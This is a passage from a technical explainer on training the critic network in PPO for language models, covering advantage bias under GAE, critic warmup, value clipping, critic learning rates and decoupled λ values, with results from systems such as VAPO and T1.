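Every token but the last gets a positive advantage, and the first gets the largest. The update therefore reinforces a response that was exactly as good as expected. Whitening doesn't fix this. If these five tokens were the whole batch, subtracting the mean of the λ = 0.95 column (0.36) would leave the first three advantages positive and make the last two negative.

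The pattern depends on a steady rise in the outputs. In the summary from Huang and colleagues, most of the rise comes in the last few tokens, and at λ = 0.95 its effect on the advantages of earlier tokens shrinks with distance. The token just before the rise would get an advantage of about 4.9, and a token 40 positions earlier would get about 0.6 if the outputs in between were flat. The advantages are still wrong and positive, but the largest are now near the end.

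### How these errors can shorten responses

Yuan and colleagues traced a failed run to this problem. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, using λ = 0.95 and a critic started from a reward model. A verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition.

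The verifier was unlikely to be making the responses shorter, because it checks only the final answer and has no obvious bias towards any length. The KL penalty wasn't the cause either, because its coefficient was 0. That left the advantages, which were higher for earlier tokens when Yuan and colleagues plotted them by position. They concluded that the policy was learning to favour early tokens over late ones, and therefore to write less.

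The slope can systematically push the policy towards short responses only if λ is below 1 or PPO's clipping contributes. In the table above, the advantages slope just as much at λ = 1, but there the plain policy gradient is correct on average for any baseline that depends only on the text so far.

A simple case shows how λ below 1 can produce it. Suppose the critic outputs 0.4 near the end of a solution. The policy can finish with the next token or first spend 20 more tokens checking its work, during which the critic keeps outputting 0.4. Both routes earn a reward of 0.8. The advantage of the finishing token is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of the token that begins the check is $0.95^{20} \times 0.4$, or about 0.14, and with a check of 100 tokens it would be about 0.002. Training therefore shifts probability from checking to finishing, although the two are equally good. At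 λ = 1, both advantages are 0.4 and the average update favours neither. If the critic correctly output 0.8, both advantages would be 0 at any λ.

This may also be why reward-model critics caused less trouble in early human-feedback work. The summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments had at most 53 tokens, so they could not get much shorter, while a model that reasons over thousands of tokens can lose much more length. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the starting policy is already strong because fine-tuning has taught it to reason at length, and that a badly matched critic can easily disrupt this pattern.

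### Starting from a language model with a new head

A critic built from the policy's weights has no learned tendency to score unfinished text low, but its scalar head starts with random weights, and their size determines how widely the initial predictions vary. The head multiplies each of the $H$ numbers in the model's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If those numbers are around 1 in size and the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the initial predictions have a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{H}$.

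Huang and colleagues use $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{H+1}$ for the head of their reward model, which gives predictions with a spread of about 1, as wide as the whole range of a verifier that outputs 0 or 1. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a critic-based method for long reasoning tasks, uses $\sigma = 1/(H+1)$ instead, which reduces the spread to about 0.016 when $H = 4096$. The critic then starts out predicting almost exactly 0 everywhere, so its EV is near 0 and it doesn't help yet, but it adds almost no noise.

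Shen and colleagues also found that the new head dominated the early gradients. For a prediction $v = w^\top h$ with error $e = v - R$ and loss $\tfrac12 e^2$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_w \ell = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h \ell = e\,w.$$

The head's gradient is proportional to the hidden state, which is large, while the gradient that flows back into the rest of the network is proportional to the head's weights, which are tiny. With $H = 4096$ and the small initialization, the first gradient is about 4,000 times as long as the second at a single token.

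A large gradient from the value head becomes a problem when the run clips gradients by their total norm. If the head alone pushes the norm to 64 and the limit is 1, clipping divides every gradient by 64, including the small ones that would teach the network to recognise promising text. Shen and colleagues raised the critic's limit from 1 to 10. Optimizers such as Adam rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, so dividing the gradients by the same number at every step would make little difference, and clipping matters mainly when that number changes from batch to batch. Logging the critic's gradient norm before clipping shows whether a run has this problem.

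### The warmup procedure

Yuan and colleagues describe value pretraining as a short sequence of steps, and later work has added some detail. A complete version looks like this:

1. Fix everything that determines the returns: the policy's weights, the mix of prompts, the sampling temperature, the maximum length, and the reward with its scaling. All of these should match the start of the main run. Set some prompts aside for evaluation.
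2. Load the critic's starting weights. If the head is new, initialize it with small weights.
3. Sample responses from the frozen policy and score them.
4. Record the critic's predictions on these responses before training on them, and compute the metrics from those predictions.
5. Train the critic to predict the observed returns, which means λ = 1 in the targets.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals, until the metrics on the held-out prompts stop improving.
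7. Start the main run from the best checkpoint, and check that EV in the first few batches is close to its value at the end of warmup.

The frozen policy should be the one the main run starts from, which isn't always the supervised model. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026), a small maths model, had two reinforcement-learning runs with group-mean baselines and used a critic only in the third.

Warmup with λ = 1 and a frozen policy is ordinary regression with fixed targets. With λ = 0.95, a critic initialized from a reward model would learn mostly from its own low predictions, which the warmup is supposed to remove.

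The log should contain the value loss, EV, the mean error and the variance of the returns. For a critic initialized from a reward model, it should also contain the mean error at different token positions. At λ = 1, the error is the unwhitened advantage, so the slope that Yuan and colleagues found appears as a mean error that is large at early positions and shrinks later. After a successful warmup, the mean error should be close to 0 at every position. Tokens should be grouped by their position from the start of the response, such as tokens 1 to 500. Grouping them by distance from the end can produce nonzero mean errors even with a perfect critic, because that distance depends on how the response turned out.

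In human-feedback runs, if the frozen policy is also the reference model, the log-ratio between them is 0 at every token, so there is no KL penalty during warmup. The critic therefore learns to predict the reward model's raw score. With $\beta$ = 0.05, once the policy has drifted to a KL divergence of 10 nats per response, the average return at the first token is 0.5 below the score, and a critic that hasn't adapted will overestimate the return by that amount. A longer warmup can't prevent this, because the penalty stays at 0 until the policy changes.

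### How much warmup helped

In runs limited to 8,000 tokens, Yuan and colleagues reached 41.9 percent accuracy on AIME with their full method, compared with 5.6 percent for plain PPO and 35.8 percent for GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the full method reached about 49 percent. The full method combines the warmup with separate λ values for the critic and the policy, so the gain over plain PPO doesn't measure the effect of warmup alone.

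Their ablation doesn't quite isolate the effect of warmup either. Plain PPO scored 5.6 percent, and the run with warmup but without separate λ values scored 29.4 percent. Both the warmup and the policy's λ seem to have changed between these runs, so the 24-point gain may not all come from warmup. The 29.4 percent run has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run in another table that used λ = 1 for the policy, while plain PPO used 0.95. The ablation has no run with separate λ values and no warmup.

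*VAPO* reports results with and without warmup. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without warmup it scored about 11, and its responses collapsed as they did with plain PPO. The researchers removed seven modifications one at a time, and removing warmup lowered the score the most. Removing the separate λ values had the next largest effect, lowering the score to 33.

Both systems started the critic from a reward model, used long responses, and set λ below 1 for the policy. A reward-model critic should do the most harm under these conditions. The results are strong evidence for warmup in this setting, but they don't show what happens without warmup when the critic starts from the language model with a small new head.

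*T1*, by contrast, used λ = 1 for both networks. One of its runs started with an untrained critic, and EV was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. The policy didn't collapse, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 43.8 to 47.2 percent by step 30. That is a gain of only three tasks, and repeated evaluations of one checkpoint can differ by about as much, so it may not be a real improvement. Still, the run is consistent with the theory that a bad critic at λ = 1 adds noise without systematically pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

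The evidence from human-feedback training is less dramatic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that pretraining the critic made optimization more stable, and recommends it as a replacement for learning-rate warmup. Raising the learning rate gradually limits how far the policy moves while the critic is still poor, whereas pretraining improves the critic before the policy starts to change. *EVPO* reports that training only the critic for 200 steps also improved on plain PPO in two small games.

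### When to stop

When Yuan and colleagues warmed up the critic, its value loss fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic adjusting to the range of the returns, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely. If they are right, stopping the warmup as soon as the loss begins to fall more slowly would produce a critic that predicts the average return well but has learned little about which tokens matter.

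EV helps to tell the phases apart. A critic that has learned only the average return has an EV of 0 and a value loss equal to the variance of the returns. For a verifier that gives 1 or −1 and a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time, that variance is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, or 0.42 in a log that includes the factor of one half. In the slow phase, the loss falls below this level. A critic can also reach this level by ranking responses correctly while some of its predictions are still far off in scale, so the mean error is worth checking too.

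The value loss should not go to zero, although *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes training until it approaches zero. Randomness in how a response continues sets a minimum for the loss on new responses. If the training loss falls far below that minimum, the critic is probably memorizing outcomes.

The critic's maximum achievable EV is easiest to estimate during warmup, because it stays fixed while the policy is frozen. With several responses to each held-out prompt, the spread of rewards within each group gives the maximum at the first token. If that maximum is 0.64 and the critic's EV there has levelled off at 0.60, more warmup can improve it very little. If EV has levelled off at 0.2, the critic is missing something that is predictable from the prompt, and the learning rate, gradient clipping and amount of data are worth checking before the policy starts to train.

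Yuan and colleagues also tested the length of the warmup by its effect on the policy. They started runs from critics with 50, 100 and 150 steps of warmup and compared the policies after 100 steps of training:

| Test | 50 warmup steps | 100 warmup steps | 150 warmup steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one try | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, 32 tries | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
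| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

(GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site. The row for 32 tries counts a problem as solved if any try succeeds.)

Going from 50 to 100 steps helped on every measure, which supports the view that the slow phase matters. The case against 150 steps is weaker. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra training might cause overfitting, but only single-try AIME accuracy fell noticeably, by five points. The other three scores barely changed, and two rose slightly. With only one number for each setting, the AIME drop could easily be noise between runs. A held-out loss that rises while the training loss falls would be much better evidence of overfitting.

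Overfitting is a real risk during warmup, since each response provides only one outcome however many tokens it has. The InstructGPT reward model, which also has a scalar output, quickly overfit when OpenAI trained it for several passes over the data. Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses throughout the warmup, which prevents the critic from memorizing individual responses, though it can still memorize repeated prompts. Shen and colleagues and *VASPO* both make two passes over a fixed set of responses, so in the second pass the critic can be measured fairly only on held-out prompts.

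Step counts from one system are a poor guide for another, because the steps differ in size and the policies and rewards differ too:

| System | Reward | Warmup |
|---|---|---|
| *Baichuan 2* (2023) | learned reward model | 20 steps |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | learned reward model | 50 iterations |
| Yuan and colleagues | verifier | 100 steps (best of three settings) |
| *VAPO* | verifier | 50 steps |
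| Shen and colleagues | verifier | two passes over responses from several policies |
| *VASPO* | verifier | two passes over a fixed set |

*VAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in a training step. If the warmup used the same batch size, its 50 steps covered about 410,000 responses. The batch size in *T1* is 512 responses, so 50 steps at that size would cover 25,600.

### Which policy's responses to use

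A critic can also fit the frozen policy too closely to be useful once the policy improves. Shen and colleagues point out that the initial policy produces few responses that are both long and correct. If most long responses in the warmup data fail, the critic may learn to treat length as a sign of failure. When the policy later learns to solve problems with long reasoning, the critic would undervalue the text that leads to those solutions.

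They address this by pooling responses from policies of different strengths. In their comparison, this improved the critic's early predictions during the main run and the policy's progress. During warmup, they also froze the critic's attention layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, the router, which selects which parts of the network process each token.

Pooling responses from different policies can bias the critic's predictions at the start of a response. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time and a stronger one solves it 80 percent of the time. If the pool has equal numbers of responses from each, the critic learns to predict 0.5 from the prompt, which is 0.3 too high for the policy that is about to train. The error should shrink later in the response, as the style and quality of the text make it clearer which policy wrote it. It should also shrink during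 the main run, where all the new responses come from the current policy. After training on the pool, a few batches of warmup on the initial policy alone could correct the offset with little compute before it affects any advantages.

### Reusing a critic from an earlier run

*T1* reports that explained variance started at −33.6 with an untrained critic. With a warmed-up critic, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

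*T1* differed from the procedure above by training the policy along with the critic. After one pass over 14,601 terminal tasks, it kept the critic and discarded the policy. The main run loaded the critic's weights without the optimizer's state and needed only two batches of responses to recalibrate the critic. *T1* also describes a trained critic as the lasting contribution of the run that started from scratch. The two curves may therefore come largely from one critic, early and late in its training, in which case the second run started well because of the critic's training in the first.

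The runs also had different rewards, tasks and initial policies, and only the second replayed the sampler's expert choices during training. The change of reward alone could explain part of the difference in EV. The first run used a binary reward. In the second, the reward was the number of passed tests divided by 20, and the number of tests varied widely between tasks, with a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35. If the policy passed half the tests on every task, the reward would be about 0.1 for a task with 4 tests and about 0.5 for one with 20. A critic could predict much of that difference by recognising large tasks from their descriptions. The ceiling on EV was probably higher in the second run, but *T1* sampled only one response per task, so it had no groups from which to estimate the ceiling.

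The drop to −33.6 also reflects the untrained critic's large errors more than the trained critic's accuracy. With a 0/1 reward, the variance of the returns is at most 0.25, so at an EV of −33.6 the standard deviation of the critic's errors could be as high as 2.9. A critic that always outputs 0 would have an EV of 0. A smaller head or a few steps of training on the average return might have removed most of the deficit without a full warmup, although *T1* didn't test this.

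The comparison does show that a critic can transfer to a new reward and a new set of tasks with very little recalibration, at least when both runs use the same model family and similar tasks. This is probably the best reason to save critics when planning several runs. Yuan and colleagues also reuse one pretrained critic checkpoint for all later experiments with the same initial policy. If the policy, reward or prompts have changed, measuring EV and the mean error on one new batch shows whether the old critic still works.

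### The cost of warmup

Warmup requires generating and scoring responses and training the critic, but it skips the policy's updates. *Baichuan 2*, a family of chat models trained with human feedback, used 20 warmup steps before 350 iterations of PPO, which added about 6 percent more steps. Warmup can take much longer for agents. A full training step in *T1* took about an hour, so 50 steps at that rate would take about two days.

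The policy doesn't change during warmup, so a team can generate all the responses in advance, on whatever hardware is available, and reuse them to compare learning rates or starting weights for the critic. Responses from evaluating the initial policy also work if the prompts and sampling settings match those of the main run. A team that has already measured its policy's success rate with matching prompts and settings, and many samples per prompt, may have most of the warmup data it needs.

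The *VAPO* result is a strong reason to warm up the critic when responses are long and λ is below 1, especially if the critic is initialized from a reward model. At λ = 1, the choice depends more on whether warmup takes less compute than the policy steps that would be wasted without it, when the policy trains on noisier advantages until the critic improves.

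## Value clipping and when it slows the critic

The critic has to keep learning after warmup, but many PPO implementations use value clipping, which limits how much it can learn from one batch. Value clipping is modelled on the policy's clip and comes from code for simulated robots and Atari games. In a language-model run, it can slow the critic for dozens of batches or have no effect, depending on the reward scale and the number of updates per batch.

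### The clipped loss and its cases

At each token, the loss takes the larger of two squared errors:

$$L = \max\!\Big[(V-\hat G)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-\hat G)^2\Big], \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = \operatorname{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\ V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v).$$

Here $V$ is the critic's current prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction stored before the update, $\hat G$ is the target and $\varepsilon_v$ is the clip range. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that $\varepsilon_v$ has the same units as the value, whereas the policy's $\varepsilon$ limits a probability ratio and has no units.

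Inside the range, $V_{\text{clip}}$ equals $V$, so the two errors are the same and the gradient is that of the ordinary squared error. Outside the range, $V_{\text{clip}}$ is constant, so the gradient is zero if the clipped error is larger.

Suppose the old value is 0.1, the target is 1 and the range is 0.2, so the limits are −0.1 and 0.3.

| Current prediction | Position | Unclipped error² | Clipped error² | Gradient step |
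|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | inside, moved toward the target | 0.64 | 0.64 | up |
| 0.0 | inside, moved away | 1.00 | 1.00 | up |
| −0.3 | outside, moved away | 1.69 | 1.21 | up |
| 0.6 | outside, moved toward the target | 0.16 | 0.49 | none |
| 1.2 | outside, just past the target | 0.04 | 0.49 | none |
| 1.9 | outside, far past the target | 0.81 | 0.49 | down |

The gradient becomes zero once the prediction passes the clipping limit on the target's side. It returns only above 1.7, where the prediction is farther from the target than the limit is. A prediction that has moved away from the target always gets its full gradient. So does any token whose target lies within the clipping range, because the unclipped error is then larger than the clipped error whenever the prediction is outside that range.

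When the critic predicts 0.6, the logged loss is 0.49 instead of the true 0.16, and it can't fall below 0.49 for this token until the next batch.

### How long a large correction takes

In this example, the first batch can usefully move the value only to 0.3. If the next batch contains similar text, its old value will be about 0.3 and its limit about 0.5. The value can then reach 0.7 in the third batch, 0.9 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth.

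If reward-model scores instead span 20 points, the old value might be 2 and the target 20. With the clipping range still at 0.2, the value reaches only 2.2 after the first batch and takes 90 batches to reach 20.

| Clip range | Batches, rewards from 0 to 1 | Batches, rewards from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

Such gaps can occur in human-feedback training when the critic starts from the reward model. In the summary that Huang and colleagues print, the reward model's output is −4.87 after the first token and the final score is 0.65. With a clip range of 0.2, a critic with those outputs would need 28 batches to raise its early prediction to the final score, and a 20-step warmup could raise it by only about 4 points.

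Noisy returns make the clipping limit harder to exceed. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 on prompts that the policy now solves 90 percent of the time, and each return is 0 or 1. The successes outweigh the failures and raise the prediction until it reaches the limit of 0.7. Beyond that, the successes contribute no gradient, while the failures still pull the prediction down. The prediction therefore settles near 0.7 for that batch, although the average return is 0.9.

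A prediction can still move past the clipping limit. Its gradient becomes zero only after it leaves the allowed range, so one large step can take it well beyond the limit. Tokens also share the critic's weights, so updates from other tokens can move a prediction whose own gradient is zero. Optimizers such as Adam also use momentum, which keeps moving the weights in their recent direction.

The policy's clip also doesn't guarantee that the probability ratio stays within its limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tracked the largest ratio while training a simulated humanoid and found that it consistently exceeded the limit of $1+\varepsilon$.

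### Why the first update is never clipped

Before the first update on a batch, the critic still has the weights that produced the old values, so $V = V_{\text{old}}$ at every token. Both squared errors are equal and the clip does nothing. A run that makes one critic update per batch is therefore using the plain squared error, whatever range its configuration lists. (An asynchronous system could be an exception, if it stores old values from an earlier version of the critic.)

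The clip can act from the second update onwards. Lambert explains that both mini-batches and repeated passes, or epochs, can trigger the policy's clip, and the same holds for the critic's. In a single epoch split into mini-batches, each response contributes to only one update, so the clip affects its tokens only if updates on other responses have already moved their predictions out of range. With several epochs, the critic trains repeatedly on the same tokens and can push each prediction to its limit directly.

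The number of updates per batch varies widely. OpenAI's settings for simulated robots used 10 epochs of 32 mini-batches, or 320 updates. Lambert gives 2 to 6 epochs as a typical range for human-feedback training. All methods in the *EasyPPO* experiments make one pass over each batch. The plain PPO baseline does a single update per batch, so its clip range of 0.2 has no effect, while the *EasyPPO* method splits each batch into four mini-batches.

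### Where value clipping came from

Value clipping appears in Baselines, the repository where OpenAI released its PPO code, but not in the original PPO paper. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces that code from its first version in July 2017 to ppo2, a November 2017 rewrite whose later revisions include the clipped value loss. Libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL then matched ppo2 closely.

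Baselines used the same clip range for the probability ratio and the value, 0.2 for robot tasks and 0.1 for Atari. This seems to be why 0.2 is so common for the critic, although a good limit for a value can't be inferred from a good limit for a probability ratio.

The clip range was less restrictive in its original setting. In the robot tasks, the code divided rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, so returns had a spread of roughly 1. Atari rewards were +1, 0 or −1 at each step, and returns could add up to many times the clip range of 0.1. But an Atari run of 10 million steps, at 1,024 steps per batch, included almost 10,000 batches to correct the critic. The runs in *EasyPPO* last 200 to 300 training steps, so a delay of 90 batches would take up 30 to 45 percent of the run.

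### Tests of whether it helps

Engstrom and colleagues tested four details of the Baselines code: value clipping, reward scaling, network initialization and a decaying learning rate. They trained agents on two simulated walking tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d, with all 16 on/off combinations of these details. For each combination, they picked the best learning rate from a grid and compared rewards across five random seeds. Reward scaling, initialization and the decaying learning rate each had a significant effect, and the best results required all three. They didn't list value clipping among the significant effects, and ICLR Blog Track summarizes the result as no evidence that it helps.

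A larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020), found that value clipping lowered performance at every clip range tested, and recommends against it. The study sampled 4,000 configurations for each of five simulated robot tasks and trained three agents per configuration. Each configuration used a clip range of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, or no clipping, while the learning rate, the advantage estimator and several other settings also varied at random. The study compared the clipping choices by their 95th percentile of performance, which approximates what a team would get after tuning the other settings.

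The same study tested the Huber loss, which limits the gradient from large errors in a different way, and it did worse than the squared error on every task. Together, the results suggest that large errors carried information these critics needed.

There is little evidence that value clipping helps. In the GitHub pull request *feat: add vloss clipping to jax ppo*, a contributor reports that adding the clip made "quite a big performance difference" on the environments they tried, presumably for the better, but the description gives no figures.

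None of these tests used a language model. The robot critics were small networks that started from random weights, and their predictions had to change a lot. Clipping could also affect up to 320 updates per batch. It should do much less harm to a warmed-up language-model critic with four updates per batch. Training a critic initialized from a reward model, with unscaled scores and several epochs per batch, is closer to the conditions in which clipping did harm.

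The one good theoretical argument for the clip is that it limits the damage from any one batch. With several epochs, a large critic can memorize which responses in the batch happened to succeed. If the critic starts at the true value of 0.5, memorization would push its predictions toward 1 for the successes and toward 0 for the failures. A clip range of 0.2 removes the gradient that would push them above 0.7 or below 0.3. Making fewer passes over the batch addresses the same problem without slowing necessary corrections.

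### Current settings

In releases from 2025, the default value-clipping range was 0.2 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and 0.5 in verl and OpenRLHF. Defaults change between releases, so it's safer to check the range in the configuration that a run loaded. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that many implementations omit value clipping.

Both *T1* and *EasyPPO* use a clip range of 0.2, but their rewards are on different scales. On the maths problems in *EasyPPO*, rewards are −1 or 1, so 0.2 is a tenth of the span. In *T1*, 0.2 equals the reward for passing four tests. The median task has only four tests, so on about half of the tasks a sensible prediction is never more than 0.2 from its target and clipping has no effect.

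The clip could matter more for *T1*'s earlier run, which started with an untrained critic and a 0/1 reward. The critic's errors may have had a standard deviation as high as 2.9, and correcting an error that large takes 15 batches with a clip range of 0.2. If that run used the same range and several critic updates per batch, the clip may be part of the reason explained variance stayed negative for so long.

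### Reading the clip fraction

Some frameworks log how often value clipping takes effect. TRL calls this metric `val/clipfrac_avg`, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation defines it as the average fraction of value updates that are clipped. The most useful version counts the tokens where the clipped error is larger than the unclipped error, because these tokens have no gradient. A count of all predictions outside the clipping range would also include those that moved away from their targets, which still get the full gradient.

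Averaging the clipped fraction over all updates understates the effect of clipping, because the fraction is always zero in the first update. If there are four updates and the fraction is 40 percent in each of the last three, the average is 30 percent. Logging the last update separately avoids this.

The clip fraction can be zero because the run makes only one update per batch, because the clip range is wide compared with the errors, or because the critic is learning too slowly to reach the limit. A zero therefore doesn't show that the critic is learning fast enough.

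Lambert treats a policy clip fraction above 50 percent as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. A high clip fraction for the critic is harder to interpret, but the signs of the errors on the clipped tokens help. If nearly all of these tokens have returns above the prediction, batch after batch, the critic's predictions are too low and the clip is delaying the correction. If the signs are mixed and the mean error is close to zero, the critic is more likely to be fitting noise in individual returns, and widening the clip range would let it fit more of that noise.

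### Widening the range, rescaling rewards or switching the clip off

If clipping is delaying a correction, the simplest change is to widen the clip range to match the spread of the returns. A range of 1.7, about one standard deviation of the reward-model scores in Huang and colleagues' setup, would shorten the 28-batch correction to four batches.

Rescaling the rewards has the same effect on the clip but also affects other parts of training. If the scores are divided by 20, the KL coefficient $\beta$ must also be divided by 20, or the penalty becomes 20 times as strong relative to the score. If the critic already predicts on the old scale, the weights and bias of its output layer must be divided by 20 too. Advantages that aren't whitened also shrink by a factor of 20. After this change, the scale should stay fixed, as it does in *T1*.

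Another option is to normalize the critic's targets with a running mean and standard deviation. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this was crucial on two of their five tasks and helped slightly on two others, but clearly hurt performance on the fifth.

The experiments support turning value clipping off rather than widening its range, since even the widest range that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried lowered performance. Setting a very large range turns the clip off in any framework. Engstrom and colleagues disabled the policy's clip this way, with a range of $10^{32}$. Without value clipping, the learning rate and gradient clipping have to keep the critic's steps to a reasonable size.

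The case for turning off value clipping is strongest during critic warmup. The policy is frozen then, so a sudden change in the critic can't affect it, and warmup is meant to move predictions that may start several points away from the returns.

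## Keeping the critic in step with a changing policy

Warmup fits the critic to one fixed policy, but every later policy update changes what the critic should predict. If the policy solves a problem 30 percent of the time at the start of a run and 50 percent of the time 50 batches later, the true value of that prompt has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. The policy also begins to write text that the critic has rarely seen. For these reasons, *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes critic training as a tracking problem.

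In a simple model of the critic's lag, the true value rises by $d$ with each batch, and training on a batch closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the prediction and the true value. The gap settles at $d/\alpha$, where training closes as much of it per batch as the policy change adds. In the example, $d$ is 0.004, so a critic that closes 10 percent of the gap per batch ends up 0.04 too low. One that closes only 2 percent is 0.13 too low after 50 batches, and the gap is still growing.

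Su and colleagues prove a convergence bound for PPO that behaves similarly. It contains a term proportional to $(\eta/\beta_c)^2$, where $\eta$ is the policy's step size and $\beta_c$ is the critic's, so the bound on the critic's error shrinks when the critic takes larger steps than the policy. The coefficient that carries this error into the policy's update is zero at λ = 1. The bound doesn't determine which ratio to use, though. Its constants are conservative, its assumptions rule out whitened advantages and don't cover neural networks in general, and a run that violates its conditions won't necessarily diverge.

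### Learning rates

Recent systems with verifier rewards typically use a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the policy and a somewhat higher one for the critic. *VAPO* explains that the critic has to update faster to keep pace with the policy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a larger ratio of critic to policy learning rate in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, where they trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on maths and reasoning problems.

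| System | Critic's learning rate | Ratio to the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| *VAPO* | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| *EasyPPO* | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 5 |
| *T1* | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 15 |

The introduction to *T1* gives its ratio as 30, which doesn't match the rates it lists. It also calls the critic "scheduled", so the ratio may have changed during training.

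The ratio of learning rates understates the difference in speed when the critic makes more updates per batch than the policy. With Adam, the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate. Hu and colleagues make 12 critic updates for every policy update, so their critic can move up to 60 times as far per batch as the policy. *EasyPPO* makes four critic updates and one policy update, so its critic can move up to 8 times as far. These are upper limits because successive updates partly cancel when the gradients are noisy.

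The mean error shows whether the critic needs to learn faster. If returns exceed predictions by a similar amount in batch after batch, the critic is lagging behind the policy, and a higher learning rate or more updates should help. If the mean error is near zero but explained variance swings widely, faster learning will probably make things worse.

### Several critic updates per batch

Hu and colleagues sample 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. The policy makes one update on all 8,192 responses, while the critic goes through them in 12 mini-batches. They justify this by saying that the critic is less sensitive to off-policy updates, meaning updates on responses from an older version of the policy. After the policy's first update on a batch, it would no longer generate those responses with the same probability, which is why PPO needs ratios and clipping for further updates. The critic is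 trained on the batch by ordinary regression, and its targets stay fixed when its weights change.

Splitting a batch into more mini-batches takes almost no extra compute, because the critic still processes each response once. Making several passes over the batch takes more compute and adds the risk of memorization.

The learning-rate schedule in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also gives the critic a head start. Both learning rates rise linearly over the first 50 optimizer steps, but the critic takes 12 steps per batch while the policy takes one. The critic therefore reaches its full rate in the fifth batch, and the policy in the fiftieth.

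The system used λ = 1, a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. Its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero model trained from the same base, in a tenth of the training steps. The two systems also differ in data and algorithm, so the result shows that frequent critic updates can work well but not how much they contributed.

### Reward decay and separate λ values

A critic that learns quickly will still lag behind the policy if its targets consist mostly of its own old predictions. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the target for a token with $n$ tokens after it is $\lambda^n$. At λ = 0.95 and $n$ = 200, this is about 0.000035. The rest of the target comes from the critic's predictions for later tokens, which are also out of date.

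Suppose the policy has improved until every response to a prompt earns 0.8, but the critic still predicts 0.4 everywhere. With λ = 0.95, the target 200 tokens before the end is 0.400014, so the critic learns almost nothing there. It learns the right value for the last few tokens, and in the next batch the tokens just before them can learn from those predictions. Even if the critic fits every target exactly, the correction moves back by only about $1/(1-\lambda)$ = 20 tokens per batch, so it would take about 400 batches to reach the start of an 8,000-token response. A real critic may be faster, because it uses the same weights at every position and can generalize from late tokens to early ones. At λ = 1, every token's target is 0.8 in the first batch.

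Yuan and colleagues therefore compute GAE twice, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call this decoupled GAE. They argue that noisy targets harm regression less than noisy advantages harm the policy gradient, so the critic can be trained on targets with more variance in exchange for less bias.

They also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation covers only the prediction subtracted at the current token, not the later predictions that enter the advantage when the policy's λ is below 1. Using separate λ values is still reasonable, but the lower the policy's λ, the more the policy gradient depends on an accurate critic.

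With the critic's λ fixed at 1, Yuan and colleagues tried four values for the policy:

| Policy's λ | AIME, one try | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The last row appears to be the same run as the ablation without decoupled GAE. If so, the 12.5-point gap between that run and the full method measures the benefit of lowering the policy's λ, not the effect of raising the critic's λ from 0.95 to 1, the change that fixes reward decay.

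*VAPO* comes closer to testing that change. Its score dropped from 60 to 33 without decoupled GAE, which the paper attributes to exponential decay of the reward signal. That explanation suggests that the critic's λ was below 1 in that run.

*VAPO* also adapts the policy's λ to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without this adjustment, the score was 45. The formula keeps the reach of the reward at about 5 percent of the response's length. At the first token, the final reward still has a weight of only about two billionths, whatever the length. Over most of the response, the advantages therefore depend on the critic's predictions, so using λ = 1 in the critic's targets is even more important.

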